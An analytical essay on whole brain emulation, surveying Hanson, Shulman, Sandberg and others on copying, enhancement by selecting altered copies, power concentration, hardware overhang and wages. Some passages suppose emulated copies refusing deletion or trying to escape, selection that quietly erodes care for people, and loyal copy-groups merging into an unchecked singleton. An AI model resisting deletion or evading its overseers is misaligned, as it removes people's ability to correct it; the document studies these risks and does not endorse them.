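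Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* describes an emulated surgeon whose work on one day has little to do with the next. The surgeon sleeps well once, and the hospital saves that state. Whenever the working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the hospital deletes it and starts a fresh copy from the saved state. The same method could preserve motivation. In Alexander's second example, an emulation goes on holiday every day, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies and works them for 24 hours. Each copy remembers constant holidays, although 99.9% of the emulations are at work.

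Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly to find the moment when it works best, then restoring that state for each short task. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. Biological humans can't return to an earlier mental state in this way. For a longer job, a copy could first learn what the job requires, and the owner could then save its state and give each part of the job to a new copy made from it.

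This is largely the same saving as Hanson's factor of two or three, so multiplying the two would count most of it twice. Most of the saving comes from skipping sleep and leisure. Alexander quotes Hanson's figures for mental fatigue, which lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, while rest restores it ten times as fast. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and avoiding tiredness altogether would save only about a tenth of the working day.

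Short-lived copies could also let one emulation convince another of something without revealing the evidence. A copy of each would go into a sealed computer, where one would explain the evidence in full to the other. The computer would report only whether the listener was convinced, then erase both copies. Two biological humans couldn't do this, because the listener would remember the evidence.

The drawback is that a short-lived copy's experience is lost when the copy ends. A surgeon restored every few hours could learn from an unusual case only by reading notes. Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation for this reason. Another drawback is the cost of storage. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, but at the cloud prices used earlier, storing each copy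 would cost about $70,000 a month. Saving only the changes would cost less.

A copy may also refuse to be deleted. Shulman expects people who care mainly about their own survival to try to escape, so the method favours people who regard deletion as a kind of forgetting, or who would die for their group.

### Adjusting the chemistry

A swallowed stimulant reaches the heart as well as the brain, and most of the brain regions it reaches are irrelevant to the task. In an emulation, a builder could change the simulated chemistry of one region for one hour. Alexander points out that an emulation has no body for the drug to harm, and that its owner could reload a backup if its mind went wrong. He expects such treatments to be far stronger and more precise than psychiatric drugs.

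This works only if the model includes the relevant chemistry. An integrate-and-fire neuron has no receptors for a drug to act on. According to the 2026 memo discussed earlier, current models of long-term learning also have no inputs for the molecular processes through which drugs, hormones and sleep affect memory. Builders would have to simulate those processes, which would take more computation, or guess their effect on each connection.

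Precise control also makes new kinds of harm possible. One is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala imagines an emulation that stops worrying about its friends dying by making itself believe they are always alive, and that may not want to be cured afterwards. Alexander is more worried about employers, who might keep workers on a permanent stimulant so that their minds could not wander, or control their reward centres. Hanson expects little slavery among emulations, since low wages would make owning a worker hardly more profitable than hiring one. Alexander replies that workers whose boss controls what feels good to them are worse off than slaves.

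### Adding neurons, senses and software

The size of a living brain is limited by the skull and by the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. An emulation has neither limit, though 10% more neurons would need roughly 2,000 more chips on the 20,000-chip machine. Sotala suggests that the extra capacity could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. He cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species.

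But those brains grew with their neurons in place. New neurons in an adult emulation would need connections, and the mind would have to learn to use them. Until it did, they might contribute nothing or disrupt working circuits.

Sotala also describes new senses, including Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light because their visual system picks out what stays the same. A codic cortex would do this for programs, so a programmer could see at a glance that two programs calculate the same series of numbers by different methods. Nobody knows how to design such a module, but researchers could try one in an emulation.

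Linking an emulation to ordinary software would be easier than linking a biological brain. Brain implants in people typically have about a hundred to a few thousand electrodes and require surgery. An emulation's program already calculates the state of every neuron, so other software could read or change any of them without damaging tissue. The emulation would still have to learn what the signals meant. The gain may also be smaller than it sounds, since anyone with a phone already has a calculator and an encyclopedia, and a direct link mostly saves the time spent typing and reading.

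### Exchanging memories and merging minds

Sotala suggests that if skills can be separated from the rest of a mind, one emulation could master a skill and pass it to all the others. Biological humans can pass on skills only by teaching, which takes years. In the extreme case, a population of emulations might keep its skills in a few shared modules and learn very little individually.

Suppose one copy of an emulation spends a year learning Portuguese while another learns surgery. The simplest way to combine them would be to add both sets of changes to the original file. Engineers can sometimes combine two artificial neural networks this way if both began as the same network, though the result may lose some skill. But many synapses would have changed in both copies of the emulation, sometimes in opposite directions, and a change that helped one copy might depend on changes the other never made.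 Hanson therefore warns that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. The merger is likely to be harder when the copies have gained more useful experience separately.

Sotala and Harri Valpola have explored a more gradual process they call mind coalescence, in which two minds connect their brains and exchange thoughts directly. With enough connections, they more or less become one. The human brain gives some idea of how many connections this might take. About 200 million nerve fibres join its two halves, and when surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can react to things the other hasn't seen.

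Hanson proposes a weaker form, in which one emulation puts parts of its brain into the same state of activity as another's to read its surface thoughts. This would work best between recent copies of the same person, whose brains still match. Strangers' brains are wired differently, so they would first need a translation between them, which nobody knows how to make. A shared memory could also carry a delusion or a hidden loyalty, and a merged mind might not keep the personality or wishes of either original person.

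### Testing many altered copies

Builders could improve an emulated brain by trial and error without understanding how it works. They could make many copies of an emulation, alter each one differently, test them and keep the best. Shulman suggests alterations that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Medical researchers can't do this with people because they can't recruit large numbers of identical volunteers or restore those they harm.

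Suppose the alterations change performance by random amounts that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *d*. The more alterations the builders test, the better the best one is likely to be:

| Independent alterations tested | Average result of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*d* |
| 100 | 2.5*d* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*d* |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9*d* |

If *d* is 5% of normal performance, the best of 1,000 is about 16% better than the original. Testing a million raises the gain to only 24%.

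Real trials would do worse. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the average alteration probably lowers performance. If it lowers performance by *d*, the best of 1,000 is only 2.2*d* better than the original.

Tests also contain luck. If the random error in a test score has a standard deviation of *e*, the expected gain from selection is multiplied by:

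d / √(d² + e²)

If the error in the scores is as large as *d*, the real gain falls from 3.2*d* to 2.3*d*, although the winner's measured gain will be 4.6*d*. If the error is 3*d*, the real gain is only 1.0*d*. The builders can cut an error of 3*d* to *d* by testing nine identical copies of each altered mind and averaging their scores.

Some altered copies will do well on the test but have seizures or lose memories. If side effects rule out 90% of all the altered copies, regardless of score, the builders choose from 100 instead of 1,000. The table adds these problems one at a time.

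| Conditions | Expected gain | If *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alterations, perfect test, average effect of zero | 3.2*d* | 16% |
| The average alteration also lowers performance by *d* | 2.2*d* | 11% |
| The test error is also as large as *d* | 1.3*d* | 6% |
| Side effects also rule out 90% of the copies | 0.8*d* | 4% |

Correlated changes are harder to handle because the builders may not notice them. Suppose alterations that raise performance also tend to make an emulation more indifferent to other people, with a correlation of 0.3. Choosing the best performer of 1,000 would then also increase indifference by about one standard deviation. A test that measures the wrong thing causes a similar problem. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with performance in the real job, half the gain is lost, and repeating the test won't recover it.

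The method becomes powerful when the builders repeat it, starting each round from the last winner. One round of 10,000 alterations gains 3.9*d*, while ten rounds of 1,000 would gain 32*d* if every round went as well as the first. Even a 4% gain per round would raise performance by almost half after ten rounds, and a 16% gain per round would multiply it by about four and a half.

But the easiest improvements probably come first. If *d* shrinks by a fifth each round, the total gain can never exceed five times the first round's. Unwanted changes add up too. With the same correlation of 0.3 in every round, indifference would rise by almost ten of its original standard deviations over ten rounds.

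Testing also takes time and money. If each of 1,000 copies works for 160 subjective hours, one round costs $1.3 billion at the $8,000 an hour estimated for today's hardware, or $2.4 million at $15 an hour. If emulations run five times as fast as biological humans, a fault that takes ten subjective years to appear takes two calendar years to find. An online forum essay on reaching superintelligence through emulation argues that judging general intelligence will be slow in subjective time, since each candidate has to attempt difficult tasks, but that repeated selection could still set off an intelligence explosion. Whether it could depends on *d*, which nobody has measured.

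### How far could anyone improve a brain model?

Hanson expects only "a limited set of tweaks". In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the program will run even if nobody knows how it works. Similarly, people who copy a brain this way wouldn't know how to redesign it. Still, he forecasts about 1,000 useful tweaks by the time competition pushes wages close to the cost of hardware.

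Alexander thinks this ignorance might not last. Brain science is slow mainly because researchers can't open and alter living brains without killing people, and the law would stop them if they tried. Emulation would remove the practical obstacle, and he expects it to remove the ethical one too. It would also let researchers see the state of every simulated neuron at every step, which no instrument can do in a living mammal. This seems the best reason to expect larger gains, though the research would come after the first emulation and could take many years.

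Sotala leaves the question open, saying the answer depends partly on whether intelligence follows from a compact theory or is a collection of special tricks, which would be slower to improve. As evidence that better methods can bring huge gains, he cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example is weak evidence about brains, because the programmers knew exactly what their program had to calculate, and nobody knows that about a region of cortex.

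The 2026 memo makes the case against large gains. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making someone much cleverer would be a far bigger change than any of these. The memo suggests that even an unenhanced emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane if its learning rules were slightly wrong.

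These examples show that a brain is sensitive to its chemistry, but they don't show that nobody can improve it. A sensitive brain would have a large *d*, so the best alterations might help a lot, while the typical one might do more damage. According to the memo, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment thought is fairly robust. The greater danger is an alteration that affects learning, because it might pass a week of tests and then change someone's personality over several years.

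If a simple change made people cleverer without doing any harm, it would probably have evolved already, so most gains are likely to have drawbacks. Hanson argues, for example, that adapting minds to extremely loyal teams could make them less mentally agile. The most promising changes are those that living bodies couldn't support, such as adding neurons or supplying existing ones with more energy. Modest improvements therefore seem likely if emulation works at all. Large ones are possible, but no experiment supports a particular estimate of their size.

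### Restoring the backup, and what that leaves out

If an enhancement makes an emulation unstable, the builders can delete the damaged copy and restore the original, which is the usual reply to fears of instability. This protects the project better than any safeguard in ordinary medicine, but it works only if someone notices the fault before the altered emulation does something that a backup can't reverse. Someone other than the emulation must also control the backup, since a wireheaded mind may not want to be restored.

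Competition would weaken the protection. Shulman warns that if an alteration raises both productivity and the risk of insanity or changed values, owners may have to adopt it or lose their business to someone who does.

Restoring the original also doesn't help the copy that suffered. Suppose 1,000 altered copies each run for a subjective month, and a tenth of them spend it in serious distress. One round would cause about eight subjective years of suffering. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that some digital minds may have moral status, though human norms won't always suit them. If emulations have moral status, these experiments would harm many people.

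Hanson regards deleting a copy made a few hours ago as a rather small loss, because another copy has almost the same memories. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes this claim and responds, "Really?" Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Only one person comes out of that machine, so even philosophers who think the person survives might object to deleting a copy while its twin lives on.

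Long tests weaken Hanson's defence. A copy that has run for ten subjective years to reveal slow-developing faults has ten years of memories that nobody else shares. Testing 1,000 copies for that long and keeping one would end 999 such lives. The builders could give the long test only to the ten copies that did best in a short one, but they would still delete nine with ten years of memories. Skipping the long test would spare those nine, but the builders would lose their best protection against releasing an unstable mind.

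The original person could agree to all this before being copied. An altered copy might no longer agree, and might be too damaged to say so. The forum essay adds that anyone willing to run such experiments on copies of themselves must not be horrified by creating many broken minds, and that this may not be a good sign in the people who decide how far the alterations go.

### What biological humans could do to keep up

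AI tools are the quickest option, since people already have them and they require no surgery. The 2026 memo argues that for almost any intellectual task, developers could probably train an AI that beats any human mind, emulated or not, at lower cost. If so, a biological human with good AI might match an emulation at most work, but only where the AI does almost all of the work by itself, because an emulation can use the same AI and direct it faster.

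Brain-computer interfaces would take longer. Sotala and Valpola envisage an "exocortex", an implant that connects to the brain and gradually takes over work done by the cortex. They see research on devices that replace the functions of the hippocampus and the cerebellum as an early step. A version that improved a healthy person's reasoning is probably decades away, because each generation of implants requires surgery and years of trials. The biological part of the brain would also still run at its old speed. Chalmers (2014) concludes in *Mind Uploading* that to match nonbiological systems, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

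Genetic selection is slower still, but the gain is calculated in the same way as for altered copies. Parents using IVF could have several embryos tested and implant the one with the best genetic score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expect the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. They assume that genetic potential among embryos from the same parents has a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points.

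That assumes a very good genetic test. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit at 9 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos, using methods from 2016 and 2017. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical and simulates the choice with genes explaining only 14% of the variation in a trait. For IQ, that would mean a gain of about 6 points.

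A child chosen this way would need 20 years or more to grow up and start work, while builders of emulations might finish a round of selection in weeks. The children also wouldn't give biological humans a lasting lead, because once they were adults, an emulation project could scan one of them and make a thousand copies.

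## Working out how few would hold the capability

A project that can copy one gifted person a thousand times has less need for the next most gifted person. Emulation could therefore concentrate an economy's work in three ways. Most emulations might descend from a few hundred original people, a few organisations might own the hardware, or a few individual minds might make most of the decisions. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, one company could own all the hardware but run copies of ten thousand different people.

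### Few originals behind most of the workers

The best surgeon in a country can operate on only one patient at a time, so hospitals also hire less skilled surgeons. A hospital that could copy the best surgeon would have little reason to run anyone else, because every emulation needs about the same hardware. A candidate who was only 1% better might get nearly all the work. In a book passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so talent stops earning a premium. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

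Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. According to Reason, he estimates a few hundred to a thousand scanned brains, each with billions or even trillions of copies. He thinks this many people would supply all the variety of skills and values the economy needed.

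The argument for concentration is stronger than the argument for that particular number, which could as easily be 100 or 50,000. The number depends on how many kinds of job have a different best candidate and how often one person is the best at several. If there were 5,000 kinds of job, each with two rival clans, and a typical clan competed in four of them, 2,500 clans would do all the work.

Two rivals per job may be enough to keep wages low. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $15 an hour and an employer spreads $300,000 of training over 1,000 copies who each work 4,000 hours. The training adds less than eight cents an hour. If one clan asks for much more than $15.08, its rival can make more copies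 and take the work. A clan with no rival could charge much more. Hanson's forecast of low wages assumes that emulations have not organised to avoid competing.

The members of a clan might well organise. Hanson expects them to trust one another more than families or identical twins do. Clans would borrow money, accept liability, bargain over pay and take part in politics as units, and would discourage their members from competing with each other. The biggest clans would know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones. In *Variations* he predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital, partly by luck and partly because employers learn which clans are best at which jobs.

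Elections would be hard to run in such a society, since a clan could win by making more copies of itself. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might work, though it would require intrusive monitoring. A thousand copies at human speed would then have as many votes as one mind running at 1,000 times human speed, so a clan would gain no votes by splitting its computing power among more copies. But whoever paid for the most computing would have the most votes. Even with better voting rules, he expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

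A clan of a billion copies of one person may still have very little power. If the copies earn barely more than the rent on their hardware, they own almost nothing, and the hardware's owner can switch them off. The original person might also have signed a contract before the scan that lets a company decide how many copies to make and what they work on. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so only the copies would be left to object.

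### Superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would make some groups of copies much more unified than a family. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

He argues that because copying is cheap, someone will make another copy of a skilled emulation as long as it earns more than its hardware costs. Wages fall and hardware rents rise until they are equal, which leaves emulations that live on their wages with nothing to spare. A modest advantage then decides who survives. Copies that accept deletion have such an advantage, because their group can restart each worker from its best saved state and discard failed experiments in training. If this doubles the work they do per dollar, the group earns twice its costs at wages that just cover an ordinary emulation's hardware. It can spend the surplus on more hardware,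 bidding up the rent until ordinary emulations can't afford the hardware they run on.

Saved states also help with trust. The group could test one emulation exhaustively, by putting it in staged situations and monitoring its program directly, and then fill a department with copies of the state that passed. Because loyalties change with experience, each copy would agree to end after a short period of work, and a fresh copy would replace it. Shulman thinks even fairly selfish people might move towards such arrangements. An emulation that is about to become two copies and cares equally about both will want them to care equally about each other.

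A superorganism could protect its trade secrets without relying on the courts to enforce patents and copyright. Anyone who finds a way to improve an emulation has to recover the cost of the research, but a customer who gets one improved worker can make a million pirate copies. The temptation to do so would be greater than with any software sold today, because labour is a much larger part of a firm's costs than software is. But the members of a superorganism would all want the group to profit, so they would limit their own numbers, keep prices up and put the money into more experiments.

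A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that the ban would last. Following Hanson, he supposes that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its economy every four weeks while the other takes five, the first economy will be about six times larger after one year and 37 times larger after two. The world economy now takes about 15 years to double. If one country doubled at that rate and the other took a quarter longer, the first would be only 2% ahead after two years. The pressure to lift a ban therefore depends mostly on the assumption of very fast growth.

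Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Such losses would be a disaster for people who value their own lives. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved states once it had built new hardware with the spoils, so it might regard the losses as ordinary deletions.

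Rival superorganisms could also make treaties that people can't. Each side would contribute copies to joint teams that could inspect everything on both territories. The teams could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. Shulman thinks enough of these agreements could join many superorganisms into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body with no rival in the world.

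### Hanson's reply, and what remains of the argument

Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but in *Shulman On Superorgs* he denies that shared values are an easy way to get them. In both nature and business, values are shared more closely at small scales than at large ones. The parts of one brain are more closely aligned than the members of a species, and a team is more united than a nation. People who agree completely about their aims can still coordinate badly. When the parts of a big system adapt to different conditions, their values may also drift apart, and the drift could be hard to find and correct. If emulation makes sharing values somewhat easier, groups should become somewhat larger, but not nearly large enough for one group to run everything.

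He also thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains without loyalty to a superorganism. Farmers, for example, have long starved if they got too little from their land, and lost out to neighbours who used theirs better. An emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This requires a willingness to accept harsh terms, which is much less demanding than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules inside a clan would take little extra effort.

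Hanson concedes that employers would probably staff each range of tasks with copies of a single, intensively trained emulation, and that those copies would agree more easily than most workers. He sees no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales. A reader adds in a comment under the post that shared values alone don't make a superorganism, because copies of a man who puts himself first all share that value and will still fight each other for resources. Shulman's argument is compatible with this, because he expects projects to select people who would accept deletion.

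Hanson's reply is convincing about ordinary work. He expects short-lived copies to do most jobs, and if a contract is enough to get them, other organizations could make the same savings as a superorganism. His reply is less convincing where no court can enforce a contract, as between hostile states. A project that wants to stay secret has a similar problem, because it can't sue a member who talks. Loyal copies would be valuable in both cases, even if they were worse at inventing things.

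His evidence about scale also comes from animals and people, none of whom can return to last week's state of mind. A group that can do this could correct drift much more easily, but it would lose what its members learned during the week. The dispute therefore depends on whether a copy can learn its job before its loyalties change, which nobody can measure without emulations. A superorganism is best suited to tasks that stay the same, such as guard duty, and worst suited to running an entire economy, which needs thousands of skills that keep changing separately. On this evidence, a loyal department, police force or army made of copies of one person is plausible, but a superorganism that runs a whole civilisation is much less so.

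### One fast mind at the top

Speed could give a single mind the power that a superorganism shares among copies that want the same thing. Hanson suggests that one very fast emulation might fill the top thousand or more management posts in a large organisation. For example, a company with 100,000 workers, in which each manager supervises ten people, needs 10,000 front-line managers. Above them are four layers of 1,000, 100, ten and one, which make 1,111 managers in total. An emulation running about 1,100 times faster than a human could do all 1,111 jobs, and every front-line manager would report to it directly.

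The company would save the time that upper managers spend explaining things to each other. For meetings, the front-line managers would temporarily run at the boss's speed. Hanson imagines that they might have to let the boss inspect their emotions through their hardware, while the boss's own emotions stay hidden. The boss would also have more time to prepare each answer, so it would tend to win arguments.

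The boss would probably also be rich. At 1,000 times human speed, it does the work of 1,000 people, earns their combined pay and rents 1,000 times as much computing. If a twentieth of the pay is left over after rent, the boss can save as much as 1,000 human-speed workers combined. Hanson expects fast bosses to own a large part of their firms, which would reduce conflict between managers and owners.

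Governments might become more centralised too. Hanson thinks strong rulers would be more practical among emulations, since a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of itself in the posts that require the most trust. The ruler could reassure wary citizens by letting copies of them examine its plans inside a sealed computer like the one described earlier.

Ageing would limit how long any such mind stayed in charge. By Hanson's own account, a mind running at a factor of 1,000 would become too rigid to compete within months. The company would have to replace it several times a year or restore it from an earlier state, losing what it had learned since then. But its successor could come from the same clan, so a change of boss might not bring in new ideas.

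Hardware like today's would allow far less concentration. At a factor of 5, a manager could supervise 50 people instead of ten. The 10,000 front-line managers would then need 200 managers above them, four above those, and one at the top. The company would have 205 upper managers instead of 1,111, a large reduction that still leaves many people to consult.

### Idle hardware and the first project

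The first successful project's power depends on how much computing it can get. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered this question for human-level AI in general. They started from a common argument that cheap computers would soon exceed the brain's processing power, that the right software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually doubted that the software would follow so quickly, and Shulman and Sandberg examined what would happen if the critics were right.

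According to Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), how quickly the first project can expand depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They will have almost nothing left for extra copies and can expand only as fast as computers improve. If it is software, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they succeed, the world will have far more hardware than one mind needs, so the first project can run many copies, or faster ones, almost at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which owners can divert large amounts of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as someone writes the software.

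Sandberg argues that software might lag because discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. He also noted that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and computer scientists 20 times more numerous, without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence. AI has advanced enormously since he wrote that, so the comparison is poor evidence about AI today. Even so, someone who is pessimistic about software should still expect human-level AI to arrive late and then spread suddenly. Sandberg finds it hard to defend a forecast in which it arrives both late and gradually.

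He adds that the same reasoning applies to emulations, where the missing ideas would come from neuroscience. If scientists needed an extra 20 years to work out how synapses change, computers would keep improving in the meantime. In his later emulation scenarios, described earlier, scarce and abundant hardware are about equally likely. He thinks abundance would be riskier, because being first would be worth so much that projects might neglect safety.

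### Scarce and abundant hardware compared

According to the 2026 memo, the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations at the end of that year. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 10,000 people. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, and there are probably more than 10 million now. Using every AI chip to run emulated scientists would therefore add about 0.1% to the research workforce.

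This ignores differences in working hours. An emulation that works 12 hours of every subjective day puts in 4,380 hours per subjective year, while a human researcher might manage 1,900. Adjusting for this makes the 10,000 workers equivalent to about 23,000 human researchers. If short-lived copies did all the work and nobody slept, the total would reach 46,000, still less than half of one per cent of the world's researchers.

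The next table keeps spending and speed the same but makes hardware cheaper. The middle row shows what would happen if the past trend in computer memory continued for 20 more years. The worker counts are not adjusted for hours.

| Price of hardware | Emulations on all AI chips | Equivalent workers | Emulations on 1% of the chips | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
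| 540 times cheaper | 1.1 million | 5.4 million | 10,800 | 54,000 |
| 10,000 times cheaper | 20 million | 100 million | 200,000 | 1 million |

The figures for 1% of the chips matter most here, because no project is likely to control them all. At $2 an hour each, 400,000 chips rent for about $7 billion a year, which a large company or a government could pay. In 2026 that money would buy the thinking of 100 people. With hardware 10,000 times cheaper, the same money would buy the thinking of a million people, or 2.3 million after adjusting for hours. One organisation could then have a research staff a tenth to a quarter the size of the world's, soon after its first emulation worked.

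If the memory trend continued, hardware would become 10,000 times cheaper in about 29 years, around 2055. If the first human emulation arrived in the late 2040s, as Schons optimistically suggests, the middle row would apply, and 1% of the chips would give their owner 54,000 workers, enough to staff a very large laboratory. Each further decade of delay would multiply the number of workers by more than 20.

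Expansion would also be much slower in the scarce case. A project with 20 emulations could grow only by outbidding other users or waiting for more chips. In the projection behind the memo's count, the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of two and a half in 2027. Even if it grew that fast every year, a project that kept its 1% share would need ten years to reach 200,000 emulations. Rivals would have most of that decade to scan brains themselves.

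Better software could shorten the wait. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 blog post, quotes Hanson's view that builders would try many shortcuts, check that the emulation stayed sane, and easily cut the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude before progress got hard. With a thousandfold cut, hardware that ran 20 emulations could run 20,000. The post adds that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of engineers, who would have learned a great deal by the time it succeeded. According to a later summary of the post, the project could then emulate those engineers and run them faster than humans, which might set off an intelligence explosion.

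However, the estimate of 20,000 chips already includes the easiest reduction, from event-driven updating. Most of those chips are needed for the memory that holds the state of the synapses, at about 20 bytes each. Cutting that memory by a factor of 1,000 would leave about a sixth of a bit per synapse, too little to record even whether each one is strong or weak. A reduction that large would probably require a different kind of model, such as a distilled network, which might no longer be the same person.

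The owners of the surplus hardware would be using it for purpose-built AI, and they would switch to emulations only if emulations were worth more. If AI could do the same research for less, the first emulation project would gain little from the hardware, and the AI companies that owned it would already have the advantage. Abundant hardware would therefore give an emulation project great power only if emulations could do something that AI couldn't, or if governments had restricted AI. Research also has diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule Hanson uses, even 100 million extra researchers would speed up the world's progress only about 3.3 times, though an organisation that kept its results secret would have sole use of them.

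### What would spread the capability

Competition would help most if rival projects were close behind. With scarce hardware, a project that led by a year might be two or three times larger than the next, and customers would have a choice. With abundant hardware, the leader could have a million workers before anyone else had one. It might still rent them out because it would need the income, and thousands of firms could then use emulations they did not own. But the leader could withdraw the service at any time or keep the best workers for itself. Hanson expects firms in an economy of emulations to be larger than today's, with bigger market shares, even though stronger competition would lower their profit margins.

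Leaks would spread the capability further when hardware is cheap. An emulation takes up about 3.5 petabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transmit in a little over three days. Running it would cost $40,000 an hour at 2026 prices, so very few people could use a stolen copy. If hardware were 10,000 times cheaper, it would cost $4 an hour, and almost anyone could. Knowledge would also leak, since engineers change jobs and scientists publish their methods, but a rival with only the methods would still have to scan a brain.

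Governments could spread the work more widely by limiting how many copies anyone may make of one person. If the limit were 1,000 copies, 20 million emulations would have to come from at least 20,000 originals, many more than Hanson expects. Employers would lose a little productivity each time they had to use the next-best candidate. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could control copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage, and countries that refused to take part would grow faster. Regulation could also have the opposite effect if only a few organisations could meet the licence conditions for running emulations, because the law would then protect them from competitors.

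Employers have their own reason to want variety, since copies of one person share the same blind spots. Hanson expects teams to mix emulations with different sources of information and styles of thinking. He also expects projects to scan people at the peak of their careers first and young people later, because the young learn new work more easily. The leading clans could therefore change as jobs do. This would give more originals a share of the work, but their copies might all still run on one company's machines.

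## Judging the danger to biological humans

Emulations could harm biological humans in four main ways. They could do people's jobs for less, leave governments too far behind to control them, make war and theft more dangerous, or change until they no longer cared what happened to people. The first requires no ill will and follows from ordinary economics.

### Wages, and living on savings

If competition between clans pushes an emulated lawyer's pay close to the cost of the hardware, a biological lawyer can't charge much more. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once projects have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs.

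With 20 more years of progress in computer memory, running an emulation for one subjective hour would cost about $15. A biological human earning $15 an hour for 1,900 hours a year would make $28,500, which is a low income in a rich country but one that people live on. If the trend continued for another ten years, the hour would cost 64 cents and a year's work would earn about $1,200. An emulation could still get by on that because it needs little besides hardware and power, whereas a biological human has to buy food.

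Biological humans wouldn't lose all their jobs at once. *If Uploads Come First* suggests that emulations would start with work that needs only crude hands and senses, such as mathematics or writing novels, and that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People also learn most of a job by watching their colleagues, and the first emulations would learn mostly from biological humans working at normal human speed, which would limit how fast they could pick up new jobs.

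Hanson nevertheless thinks most biological humans could get richer. Emulations would borrow to pay for their hardware and repay the loans from their wages, so people who owned stock in the lenders would collect much of what emulations earned. Biological humans would own a shrinking share of a fast-growing total of wealth, and Hanson compares them to today's retirees.

Whether this works for a household depends on its savings and how fast the economy grows. Suppose two households each spend $40,000 a year and lose all their earnings. One has $100,000 invested across the whole economy and the other has nothing. The table shows how the first household would do if its investments grew as fast as the economy, prices stayed the same and it paid no tax.

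| Economy doubles every | Yearly return | Savings needed to live on the return | What happens to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years (about today's rate) | 4.7% | $846,000 | Runs out in the third year |
| 5 years | 15% | $269,000 | Runs out in the fourth year |
| 2 years | 41% | $97,000 | Grows slowly |
| 1 year | 100% | $40,000 | Reaches $160,000 after a year |

The household with savings therefore needs an economy that doubles about every two years. If the economy doubled every month, which is slower than Hanson expects, savings of about $3,300 would be enough. The household without savings has no income however fast the economy grows, and could live only on charity or taxes paid by those who gained. Hanson would rather tax emulations and compensate the losers than ban copying, but he admits that political systems often fail to make such deals.

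Savings might not be enough even in a fast-growing economy, because emulations would compete with people for land and energy. If the first household's living costs rose as fast as its investments, its $100,000 would last two and a half years, however fast both grew. Many families also have most of their wealth in one house, not in the broad mix of assets that Hanson's argument assumes, and a house near an office district might lose its value when the offices empty.

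Writing on Econlib about Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that Hanson's scenario would make biological humans immensely prosperous, but he doesn't believe the economy could grow that fast. He says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because of too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which bottleneck no amount of technology could overcome in a year. Another reader pointed out that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity, a building and a network connection, all of which an economy might multiply quickly.

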